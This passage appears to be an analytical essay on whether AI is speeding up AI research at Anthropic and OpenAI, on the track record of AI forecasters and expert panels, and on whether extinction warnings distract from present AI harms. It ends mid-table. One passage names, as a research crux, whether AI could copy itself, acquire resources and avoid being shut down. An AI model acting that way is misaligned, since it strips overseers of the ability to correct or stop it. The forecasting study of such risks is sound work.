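If AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) calculates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works for METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the redacted parts.

Suppose half of all progress normally comes from training models on more chips and half from better algorithms. If chip growth stays the same, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to contribute 1.5 units instead of 0.5, so algorithmic progress must be three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

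Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

**algorithmic progress = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)**

Without extra chips, doubling the pace of research takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour uplift must keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for October 2026 is an uplift of about ten, as if each researcher did ten days' work every day.

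The estimated uplift depends heavily on how much of the acceleration AI caused. If AI caused a 1.7x acceleration, the same method gives an uplift of about 5.8, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If AI caused 1.3x, the figure from the analysis that includes other laboratories, the uplift is about 2.6, which is impressive but much easier to believe.

Anthropic's staff did report something close to Cotra's figure. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, they said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly twice what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

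In July, METR (2026) based another estimate on code output: Anthropic's contributors were producing eight times as much code as before. This does not make them eight times as useful, because people write more code when it takes less effort. In the simplest version of METR's model, total uplift is the coding speed-up raised to the power of coding's share of the work. An eightfold speed-up gives an uplift of 8^(1/3), or 2, if coding was a third of the work, and about 2.8 if it was half. METR concluded that the uplift was plausibly more than twofold. The best internal models have arrived since, but reaching 12 would take a very large jump.

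### People are bad at judging their own speed

In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers, who worked on real tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

If "20% faster" means finishing in 80% of the time, they misjudged the effect by a factor of 1.19 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.5. The same error would reduce Anthropic's 12 to a still enormous 8. The trial is therefore a good reason to distrust such reports, but it doesn't show how much to discount them, especially as people may exaggerate more when they are excited about a new model.

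The 19% slowdown is also out of date as a description of AI tools. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described new data on how AI accelerates programmers. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI increased the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question, and their speed by 3 times. Respondents also retrospectively credited AI with a gain of 1.3 times in March 2025, around when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. They were different people doing different work, so one result doesn't refute the other, but the mismatch is a little suspicious. METR's own employees gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

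METR was already sceptical of Anthropic's surveys before the November assessment. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) thought the staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

### What OpenAI's figures add

OpenAI has published more about its own research than Anthropic has allowed METR to publish. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, AI systems that work through programming tasks on their own. Between March and October, the share of two- to four-hour tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46%. For four- to eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

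Agents completed 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved, so the rise may not reflect ability alone.

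Completing more tasks does not necessarily make research faster. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the same study, gives a more direct measure of the pace of AI progress. OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch index, compared with Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year for the leading models since late 2024. The ratio is about 1.2, far below Anthropic's 1.9, though the two periods overlap, so the comparison probably understates any recent acceleration. OpenAI staff also said that people had supplied most of the main ideas behind its latest models. One researcher still felt better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure that this would last.

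In the study, OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep the most advanced agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. This question doesn't require people to estimate how much faster they work with AI.

Separate data from OpenAI suggest that its progress may have quickened more recently. The company published its models' *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It took the measurements before any further training to make the models useful. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved sharply up to GPT-6.2. Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount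 of text. Even if the improvement is real, the curve can't show whether AI caused it.

### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer endorsing METR's findings, but on 22 November he described why he had become uncomfortable with that position. His objections are the most detailed public challenge to the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration.

One objection is that some of the acceleration may come from more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but was less definite about the chips researchers use to try out ideas. Tadepalli doubled the usual growth in this experimental computing power in a model by Ryan Greenblatt, and found that overall progress would rise to 1.24 times the old rate with no change in AI's help. He thinks such growth is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more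 productive should give them more chips. He expects this growth to explain roughly as much of the acceleration as AI does.

METR considered computing power for experiments as a possible bottleneck and still attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but its reasons are redacted, so Tadepalli can't examine them. If extra experiments account for 1.24x, as he estimates, something else must account for the remaining 1.9 ÷ 1.24, or about 1.5x. And if Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still an indirect cause, but that loop would be slower, since it could only run as fast as the company could obtain chips.

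He then disputes the staff polls. He had earlier shown that an uplift of 7 would be enough to produce an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.6x, but he now thinks an uplift of 7 has absurd implications. In the model he uses, it would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, to losing its best AI.

The figures for researchers fit a simple rule, in which working *s* times as fast is worth as much as having *s*² times as many people:

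**share of staff worth giving up = 1 − 1 ÷ s²**

With *s* = 7, this formula gives 98%. Solving it for *s* using OpenAI's median answer of 40% gives *s* = 1 ÷ √0.6, or about 1.3. The answer about computing power gives nearly the same value of *s*. An uplift of 1.3 would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be slightly higher.

He also suspects that the wording of the polls inflates the answers. People who call themselves "12 times as productive" might hesitate to say "1,100% more productive", although the two mean the same. He reviewed METR's report in eight hours with AI and thinks the review would have taken a full working week without it, a fivefold gain. But he doesn't believe AI makes him five times as fast in general.

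This is a strong argument against the figure of 12, but the 1.3 has problems too. As Tadepalli describes the question, OpenAI's staff compared the newest agents with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, rather than with no AI. If GPT-5.2 doubled their speed, the total uplift would be 2 × 1.3, or 2.6. The staff were also answering a hypothetical question about losing colleagues, which may be no easier to judge than one's own speed. The two companies may also differ, since the index suggests a much smaller acceleration at OpenAI than at Anthropic.

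An uplift between 2 and 6 would fit most of this evidence, and the published data can't narrow the range much further. At the low end, AI explains a modest acceleration, like the one METR found when it included other laboratories, while at the high end it explains most of the 1.9x.

Google DeepMind's recovery is a different kind of evidence. Many people, including Tadepalli, had stopped counting the company among the leaders because they assumed better internal models would keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. Its new Gemini models then scored very well on benchmarks. Tadepalli thinks the research automation results in Google's Gemini 4 safety report are closer to OpenAI's results than to METR's picture of Anthropic.

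He accepts that DeepMind may still be behind on internal models. A company can release its best work sooner than a rival that holds models back, and it can make up for weaker AI with more chips or better human ideas. So DeepMind's return is good evidence against the view that rivals can no longer catch the leaders, but weaker evidence against a speed-up of 1.3x or even 1.7x, which rivals could offset for a while.

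Tadepalli's first objection is that AI able to automate AI research might still struggle in other fields. This objection would hold even if METR were right about everything at Anthropic. In his conversation with Patel, Kokotajlo predicts that such limitations will mostly disappear once automated research speeds up, because the resulting AI will learn quickly from all kinds of experience. Nothing yet directly supports that prediction. OpenAI's figures of 79% and 25% show how uneven AI's abilities are even within AI research, where companies have the most data and the strongest motive to improve them.

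### What to look for in 2027

A single doubling of speed fits both sides' views. Kokotajlo's forecast requires the acceleration to continue, with each improvement in AI increasing the pace further. A steady 2x would fall short of an explosion, though on Cotra's reasoning it would still mean that AI's help was growing, since researchers would be using up ideas faster.

| Evidence in 2027 | Favours a strong feedback loop | Favours a weak one |
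| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's index | Growth rises towards three times the old rate or more | Growth falls back towards the old rate |
| Released models | Several companies' public models show the acceleration | Only one company's internal models show it |
| Computing power for experiments | Progress stays fast although this grows at its usual rate | Progress speeds up only where this has grown unusually fast |
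| Surveys like OpenAI's | Staff would give up most of their team to keep AI | The answer stays near 40% |
| Main ideas behind new models | AI supplies many of them | People still supply nearly all of them |
| Gap between companies | The company with the best internal AI pulls ahead | Rivals with weaker internal AI keep catching up |
| Work outside AI research | AI improves quickly even where success is hard to grade | Gains stay mostly in coding, mathematics and similar work |

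Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo would presumably expect at least as much, so these achievements, though striking, should do little to favour one man's forecast over the other's.

Companies could settle some of these questions sooner. In the November statement that ETV Bharat quotes, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic promised that the company would share its own analysis of its pace within weeks. The analysis would also cover Anthropic's position under its safety policy, which sets a threshold that is met when AI has made progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. The analysis would be most useful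 if it included the growth in computing power for experiments, because that would test Tadepalli's main alternative explanation. OpenAI could repeat its survey with "no AI" as the comparison. Better still, a company could take AI away from randomly chosen projects for a few weeks and measure the effect, though its researchers will strongly object if the uplift is anywhere near ten.

A deliberate slowdown would make the evidence harder to interpret. If companies hold back training runs for safety, their models will improve more slowly whether or not AI is speeding up the research, and a sceptic could mistake the pause for a bottleneck. Outsiders would need to know how many chips each company had left idle, and why, before they could treat slow progress in 2027 as evidence against the feedback loop.

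## How good long-range forecasters and expert panels have been

Anyone who needs a date before that evidence arrives has to rely on forecasters. The AI Futures Project, which thinks a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027, is a few people who work closely together. Larger panels mostly give later dates, some by decades, but these are hard to treat as a reliable average because the panels are forecasting different things and their record on AI is mixed.

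### What the panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, and puts the same questions to superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives both groups' answers from spring 2026. Metaculus, where anyone can forecast, has two long-running questions about AGI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. It released its latest round in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The newest survey is a small one by the news site Cybernews, which questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results.

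| Who and when | What has to happen | Condition | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April to May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI on sale beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | It happens before 2100, which they give an 80% chance | Median 2050, middle half 2039 to 2065 |
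| Same, superforecasters | Same | Same, also 80% | Median 2047 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI", July 2026 | One system passes a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and a language test, and learns a 1984 video game | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system", July 2026 | One system passes a two-hour conversation test against expert questioners, assembles a model car, and does very well on knowledge and programming tests | None | October 2032 |
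| AI Impacts, December 2024, in Portfolio | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues undisrupted | 50% by 2042 |
| Same | Machines could do every occupation | Same | 50% by 2098 |
| Cybernews, October 2026, in Playtech | AI at least matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not trained for | None | 22.3% say it exists, 24.3% expect it within two years, 19.4% in three to five |

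The condition in the first row changes the date. Experts give AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and 2050 is their median only if it does. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%, and by 2065 it is 60%, so their unconditional median falls in the late 2050s. (This is rough, because it treats the medians of a group as if they were one person's forecast.)

That row is also a forecast of what other panellists will say, and this kind of question is easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute once presented 23% as the probability that experts gave to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. Panellists had in fact predicted what share of the panel would pick that scenario as the closest match, and the institute later corrected the error, as recorded in the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

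### How much of the spread is definition

The two AI Impacts dates come from the same survey of researchers but are 56 years apart. They should be nearly identical, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. Both questions ask what machines could do, regardless of whether anyone uses them. A contributor to the discussion of *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor* argues that costs, laws and people's preferences should make the second date only slightly later than the first. AI Impacts doesn't know why the difference is so large.

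The gap has been shrinking. It was just over a century in the 2022 survey and 69 years in the 2023 survey, which gave dates of 2047 and 2116, according to the peer-reviewed account that Korzekwa co-wrote. But researchers who give such different answers to nearly the same question don't have a settled picture of the future, and quoting only 2042 or only 2098 leaves out one of their two answers.

By comparison, experts and superforecasters who answered the same question in 2026 were three years apart, so wording can matter far more than who is answering. But wording probably doesn't explain the whole difference between forecasts. Metaculus's harder question requires a robot that can build a model car, which the Forecasting Research Institute's does not, yet the Metaculus date is 18 years earlier. Some of that gap may be because a fixed list of tests is easier to pass than "every occupation",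 and some because the people who forecast AGI on Metaculus expect faster progress. Nobody has put both questions to both groups, so the two effects can't be separated.

Experts also disagree when they answer identically worded questions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that each expert's own uncertainty accounts for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts and disagreement between experts for the other half, so a single expert's range will miss about half of the spread. When asked in 2025 how likely AI was to solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, a quarter of the panel's experts gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less, according to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

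Survey results also depend on who answers. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and about 10% replied, leaving 1,580 people after it removed those invited by mistake. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies publish less than they used to, which may push the survey's dates later. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies. Company researchers are worth listening to because they see unreleased models, but many own shares, which could bias their forecasts.

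The Cybernews figures need even more care. Two thirds of the 103 researchers said that AGI exists or will come within five years, but 52.4% said that it needs a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% must therefore hold both views, which are consistent only if they expect the breakthrough within those five years.

### Sixty years of predicting AI

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Twenty years is soon enough to interest an audience, but few people will remember to check the prediction when the time comes.

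Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates, but this finding came from a spreadsheet error. Grace pointed out in 2016 that the published data did not sort people into experts and non-experts, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the comparison was a mistake. People still cite it. Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* mentions it next to the philosopher Émile Torres's complaint that polls of AI experts have a poor track record, and says experts were "no more accurate" than non-experts. Similar dates would not have shown this even if the finding had been correct, since many of the dates had not yet come.

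The forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys haven't stayed twenty years away. In 2016, researchers expected machines to be able to do every task within 45 years. That fell to 37 years in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 at the end of 2024. The last figure is inside Armstrong and Sotala's range, but the predicted date moved 19 years earlier over those eight years, from 2061 to 2042.

Recent predictions have missed on both sides. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 famous claims. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only one had come true. The failures include claims that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The ledger deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so it probably overstates how often AI forecasts are too early.

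Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Superforecasters and the general public had greatly underestimated progress, AI experts had also underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts for the end of 2026, published in March 2025, were also too low. His rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months.

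These two verdicts are compatible. If someone predicts that something will happen "within six months" and it takes a year, that is a miss in the ledger and a small error by Todd's measure. Pass-or-fail grading is right for someone who had to act by the deadline, but the size of the miss is more informative for judging the general speed of AI progress.

### How far ahead skill lasts

Forecasting superintelligence for 2040 or 2060 requires skill at predicting decades ahead. Hardly anyone has measured that skill, because researchers have to wait decades to check the forecasts. Philip Tetlock and colleagues did measure it in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), using forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters had estimated how likely particular countries were to acquire nuclear weapons, and particular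 national borders to shift, within 5, 10 and 25 years.

Specialists were better than generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, but they had no advantage on border changes, even over the short range. Accuracy fell on both topics the further ahead the forecasts were, and it fell faster on borders. This makes sense, because a bomb programme needs reactors or enrichment plants that take years to build, and a specialist knows which governments have them. Borders tend to move when a state suddenly collapses or loses a war.

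Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Such changes are slow and rare, so a person who predicts "no change" for every country will usually be right, even over 25 years. The result also depends on a few events. The researchers calculated that the specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and that a nuclear war would have eliminated it.

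AI resembles both subjects in some ways. Data centres, like reactors, take years to build and are hard to hide, so a specialist may be able to estimate fairly well how much computing power companies will have in 2030. AI research that speeds itself up is more like a border change, because it could fail to happen for years and then begin suddenly. The study gives no reason to think that anyone can forecast that kind of change well 25 years ahead.

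AI systems may eventually help with forecasting. According to Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published on Astral Codex Ten in November 2026, they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. They have done worse on conditional questions, the kind a government needs answered when it considers a slowdown. The researchers Alexander spoke to thought AI systems still trailed top superforecasters on these.

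### The 2022 tournament and what happened next

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is the best test of whether argument brings forecasters together. It involved 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some in AI and others in subjects such as nuclear war and pandemics. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-month process in four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts, then joined teams that mixed the two groups, and finally read another team's reasoning before giving their last answers.

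The AI experts and superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts. The AI experts' final estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The experts also gave a higher chance of extinction from all causes, 6% compared with the superforecasters' 1%.

Some of the tournament's short-range questions could be scored by the summer of 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025), which is a Bayes factor of 3.7 (8.6 ÷ 2.3) in the experts' favour. Across four such questions on AI, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The experts deserve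 some credit for this, but they had still thought those outcomes unlikely.

The participants who did well on these questions disagreed about extinction, so everyone else can't simply lean towards their estimate. The institute found no relationship between a participant's short-range accuracy and how much existential risk they saw, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all subjects. Neither the superforecasters' good record elsewhere nor the experts' better result on AI progress shows that the group's extinction estimate (0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for experts) is the better one.

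There is another reason why being right about speed doesn't settle the argument about extinction. On the institute's 2026 panel, experts and superforecasters both give AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Raising that to certainty would increase anyone's risk estimate by only a quarter (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25), unless an earlier arrival also made AI more dangerous. The panel and the tournament included partly different people, and AGI isn't superintelligence, but an eightfold gap in risk estimates is far too large to come from the chance of arrival alone, so most of it must come from different views of what happens afterwards.

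Superforecasters do take danger from AI seriously. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, they give a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, while experts give 62%. The two groups disagree about whether such harm could escalate to human extinction.

Both groups have since forecast faster progress, though perhaps still not fast enough. In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 14% on a very hard programming benchmark in 2026, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that results were outpacing most such forecasts. In the spring of 2026, experts predicted that the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters predicted 3.5. Before the survey closed,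 METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The superforecasters, who had expected slower progress than the experts in 2022, now expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, while the experts expected 2030.

### Why the groups stay apart

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes how they spent about two months looking for the source of their dispute. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

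The participants also searched for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by about one percentage point on average. This suggests that leading indicators are unlikely to produce agreement about catastrophe soon, even if they do settle how fast AI is improving.

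The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or wellbeing. Many of the sceptics apparently accept that AI could go very badly but doubt that it will this century.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong studied the same question without bringing anyone together. In *Why They Disagree* (first released in December 2025, revised in September 2026), they used AI models to break down what guests said on Lex Fridman's podcast into conclusions and the premises behind them. They then compared optimists with pessimists and looked for *root* disagreements, the ones that would remain if all the others were resolved.

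| What the root disagreement is about | Existential risk | Jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causes (what leads to what) | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Definitions (the remainder) | about 4% | under 1% |

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy are a typical pair. Both think extinction would be unacceptable, and they largely agree about what AI can do today. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with good systems keeping bad ones in check, so that people can correct their mistakes. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and thinks people could not recover from an existential failure.

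The percentages are less reliable than they look, because about three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the models had to supply. Speakers left out values more often than any other kind of premise. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no objection to 196, but that doesn't test whether the models sorted the disagreements correctly. Podcast guests are also an unusual sample. The finding is more believable because, as Koçak and colleagues note, the months of face-to-face argument at the Forecasting Research Institute also suggested that people disagreed more about causes and forecasts than about morals.

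The low figure for values applies to a dispute about how dangerous AI is. Values might matter more in a dispute about what to fund first. Someone could agree with Yampolskiy about every cause and forecast but still think that a lender must stop wronging its applicants before anyone spends money on future dangers. Values made up about a third of the disagreements when the podcast guests discussed AI companions, so the method can detect conflicts over values.

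METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a small pilot survey of eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the specialists gave a median 20% chance that six years of AI progress would soon happen in two, and the superforecasters gave 8%. When the question supposed that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, estimates rose to 18%. Six years of progress in two would be a threefold speed-up. METR has since estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, which is some way towards the outcome both groups thought unlikely, though it covers only one company and one year.

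### What the record supports

Simon's forecast was at least four decades too early, while the superforecasters' forecasts in 2022 were much too late. Misses like Simon's are a good reason to distrust anyone who is nearly certain of 2027, but they don't justify automatically adding twenty years to a short forecast. Over the past few years, that correction would usually have made the forecast worse.

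The recent record supports only a small discount on company leaders' forecasts. Under Todd's rule, their claims come true in one to three times the stated period, as they recently have. If that continues, a milestone that a leader said in November 2026 was 12 months away would arrive between November 2027 and November 2029. The rule comes from 18 months of mostly modest predictions, and it could fail for something as large as a superhuman AI researcher. Simon's twenty-year forecast is still unfulfilled after more than three times that long.

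The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give an 80% chance that AGI comes this century and, if it does, a 25% chance that it comes by 2039. Together, these estimates imply a 20% chance of AGI within 13 years, which matters to anyone who cites the slower panels as a reason to relax. The estimate uses one of the most demanding definitions in the table, and the panel's recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow. The same experts leave a 40% chance that AGI comes after 2065 or not at all. A planner guided by the forecasting record would keep substantial probability on both early and late arrival, and would want a strong argument, not just a panel's median, before ruling out either.

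## Do the two sets of risks compete or overlap?

A planner who takes both early and late dates for superintelligence seriously may want to spend on it and on present harms at once. Many critics doubt that this works, because they think talk of superintelligence distracts people from the damage AI is already doing. Warnings about extinction might make the public less worried about fraud or bias, draw money and skilled people away from those problems, or lead governments to write laws about runaway AI instead of unfair lending. Any one of these could happen without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

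Fear of extinction and investment in AI both rose sharply in 2023, but the timing alone is weak evidence that one caused the other. Some critics argue that the fear fed the hype, which then drew attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT drew investors to AI and the rush to build it then gave people more reason to be afraid. More investment also wouldn't necessarily make anyone neglect present harms. The paper acknowledges that executives who oppose regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from those harms, but they would have a motive to do that even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

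### What extinction headlines do to public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, warning that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Others read five about present problems such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across topics.

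Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | — | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | — | +0.12 |
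| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | — | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | — | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, a few differences will look real by chance, so they adjusted their *P-values* (the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect). Only the two results on existential catastrophe and the +0.18 had adjusted P-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction and, in one study, slightly more worried about present harms too. That +0.18 is the best experimental evidence that attention to one set of risks can raise concern about the other, though Study 3 only weakly supports it.

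The awkward result comes from Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The adjusted P-value was 0.051, just above the 0.05 threshold. Study 3 was larger and found no such fall. Its unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as Study 2's. A simple average of the two results is about −0.15 points. If extinction headlines do distract readers from present harms, the effect is probably small.

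Reading five headlines once is very different from hearing about superintelligence for years, as ministers, editors and foundation staff do. Ratings also can't show every kind of competition, because a person can give every risk a nine, but a minister has to choose which bill to introduce. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

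*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Both could be right, since the public might worry as much as ever about biased software while officials spend their meetings on something else. Arvind Narayanan had once made the distraction argument himself, but when the experiments came out he said he had been wrong. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, and he didn't think the argument was true of advocacy groups and policy either.

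### Messages that move people to act

People who care about a risk may still do nothing about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages would make people more likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, so each message appeared about 3,500 times.

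Unlike a rating scale, this method forces people to choose between themes. Jobs scored highest, the theme of children also did very well, and existential risk came last. Even among 18- to 24-year-olds, existential risk came only fourth out of six. So present and personal worries ranked above extinction when people had to choose, the reverse of what the distraction argument predicts.

However, the test measured only which messages people find compelling, not whether hearing one makes them care less about another. Each theme had only three messages, and an odd one about a chatbot therapist lowered the mental-health score. The survey also came before the AI incidents of 2026, which may have made loss of control seem less abstract.

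Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, want policies against catastrophic AI risk and suggest campaigning on jobs and children to get them. They point out that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the famous extinction warnings and rose only in August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots. A present harm seems to have drawn attention to AI policy in general, although search data can't show what kind of policy people wanted. A campaign built on those stories might win a law that protects teenagers from chatbots but does nothing about superintelligence.

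### Who gets the money

Only partial figures seem to exist for spending on either set of risks. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 main funders of AI safety work, which mostly concerns extreme risks. Their entries add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes what appears to be the largest commitment on present AI harms, a five-year pledge by ten foundations.

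Global health funding is better documented. OECD's *Latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026) puts direct health aid from donor governments at $17.6 billion in 2024. Total health aid is larger because it includes money from foundations and bodies such as the World Bank. In September 2025, Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025) quoted a preliminary total of $39.1 billion for 2025, based on a fall of more than a fifth. The institute that produced the estimate now puts that fall at 12%, with a further 5% in 2026, according to Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026). If the institute's figure for 2024 is unchanged, the total would be about $43 billion in 2025 and $41 billion in 2026.

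| Area | Money | Main weakness of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme AI risk | $566 million in 2025, $1.85 billion expected in 2026 | Counts some grants twice, includes some work on pandemics, and leaves out most spending by companies and governments |
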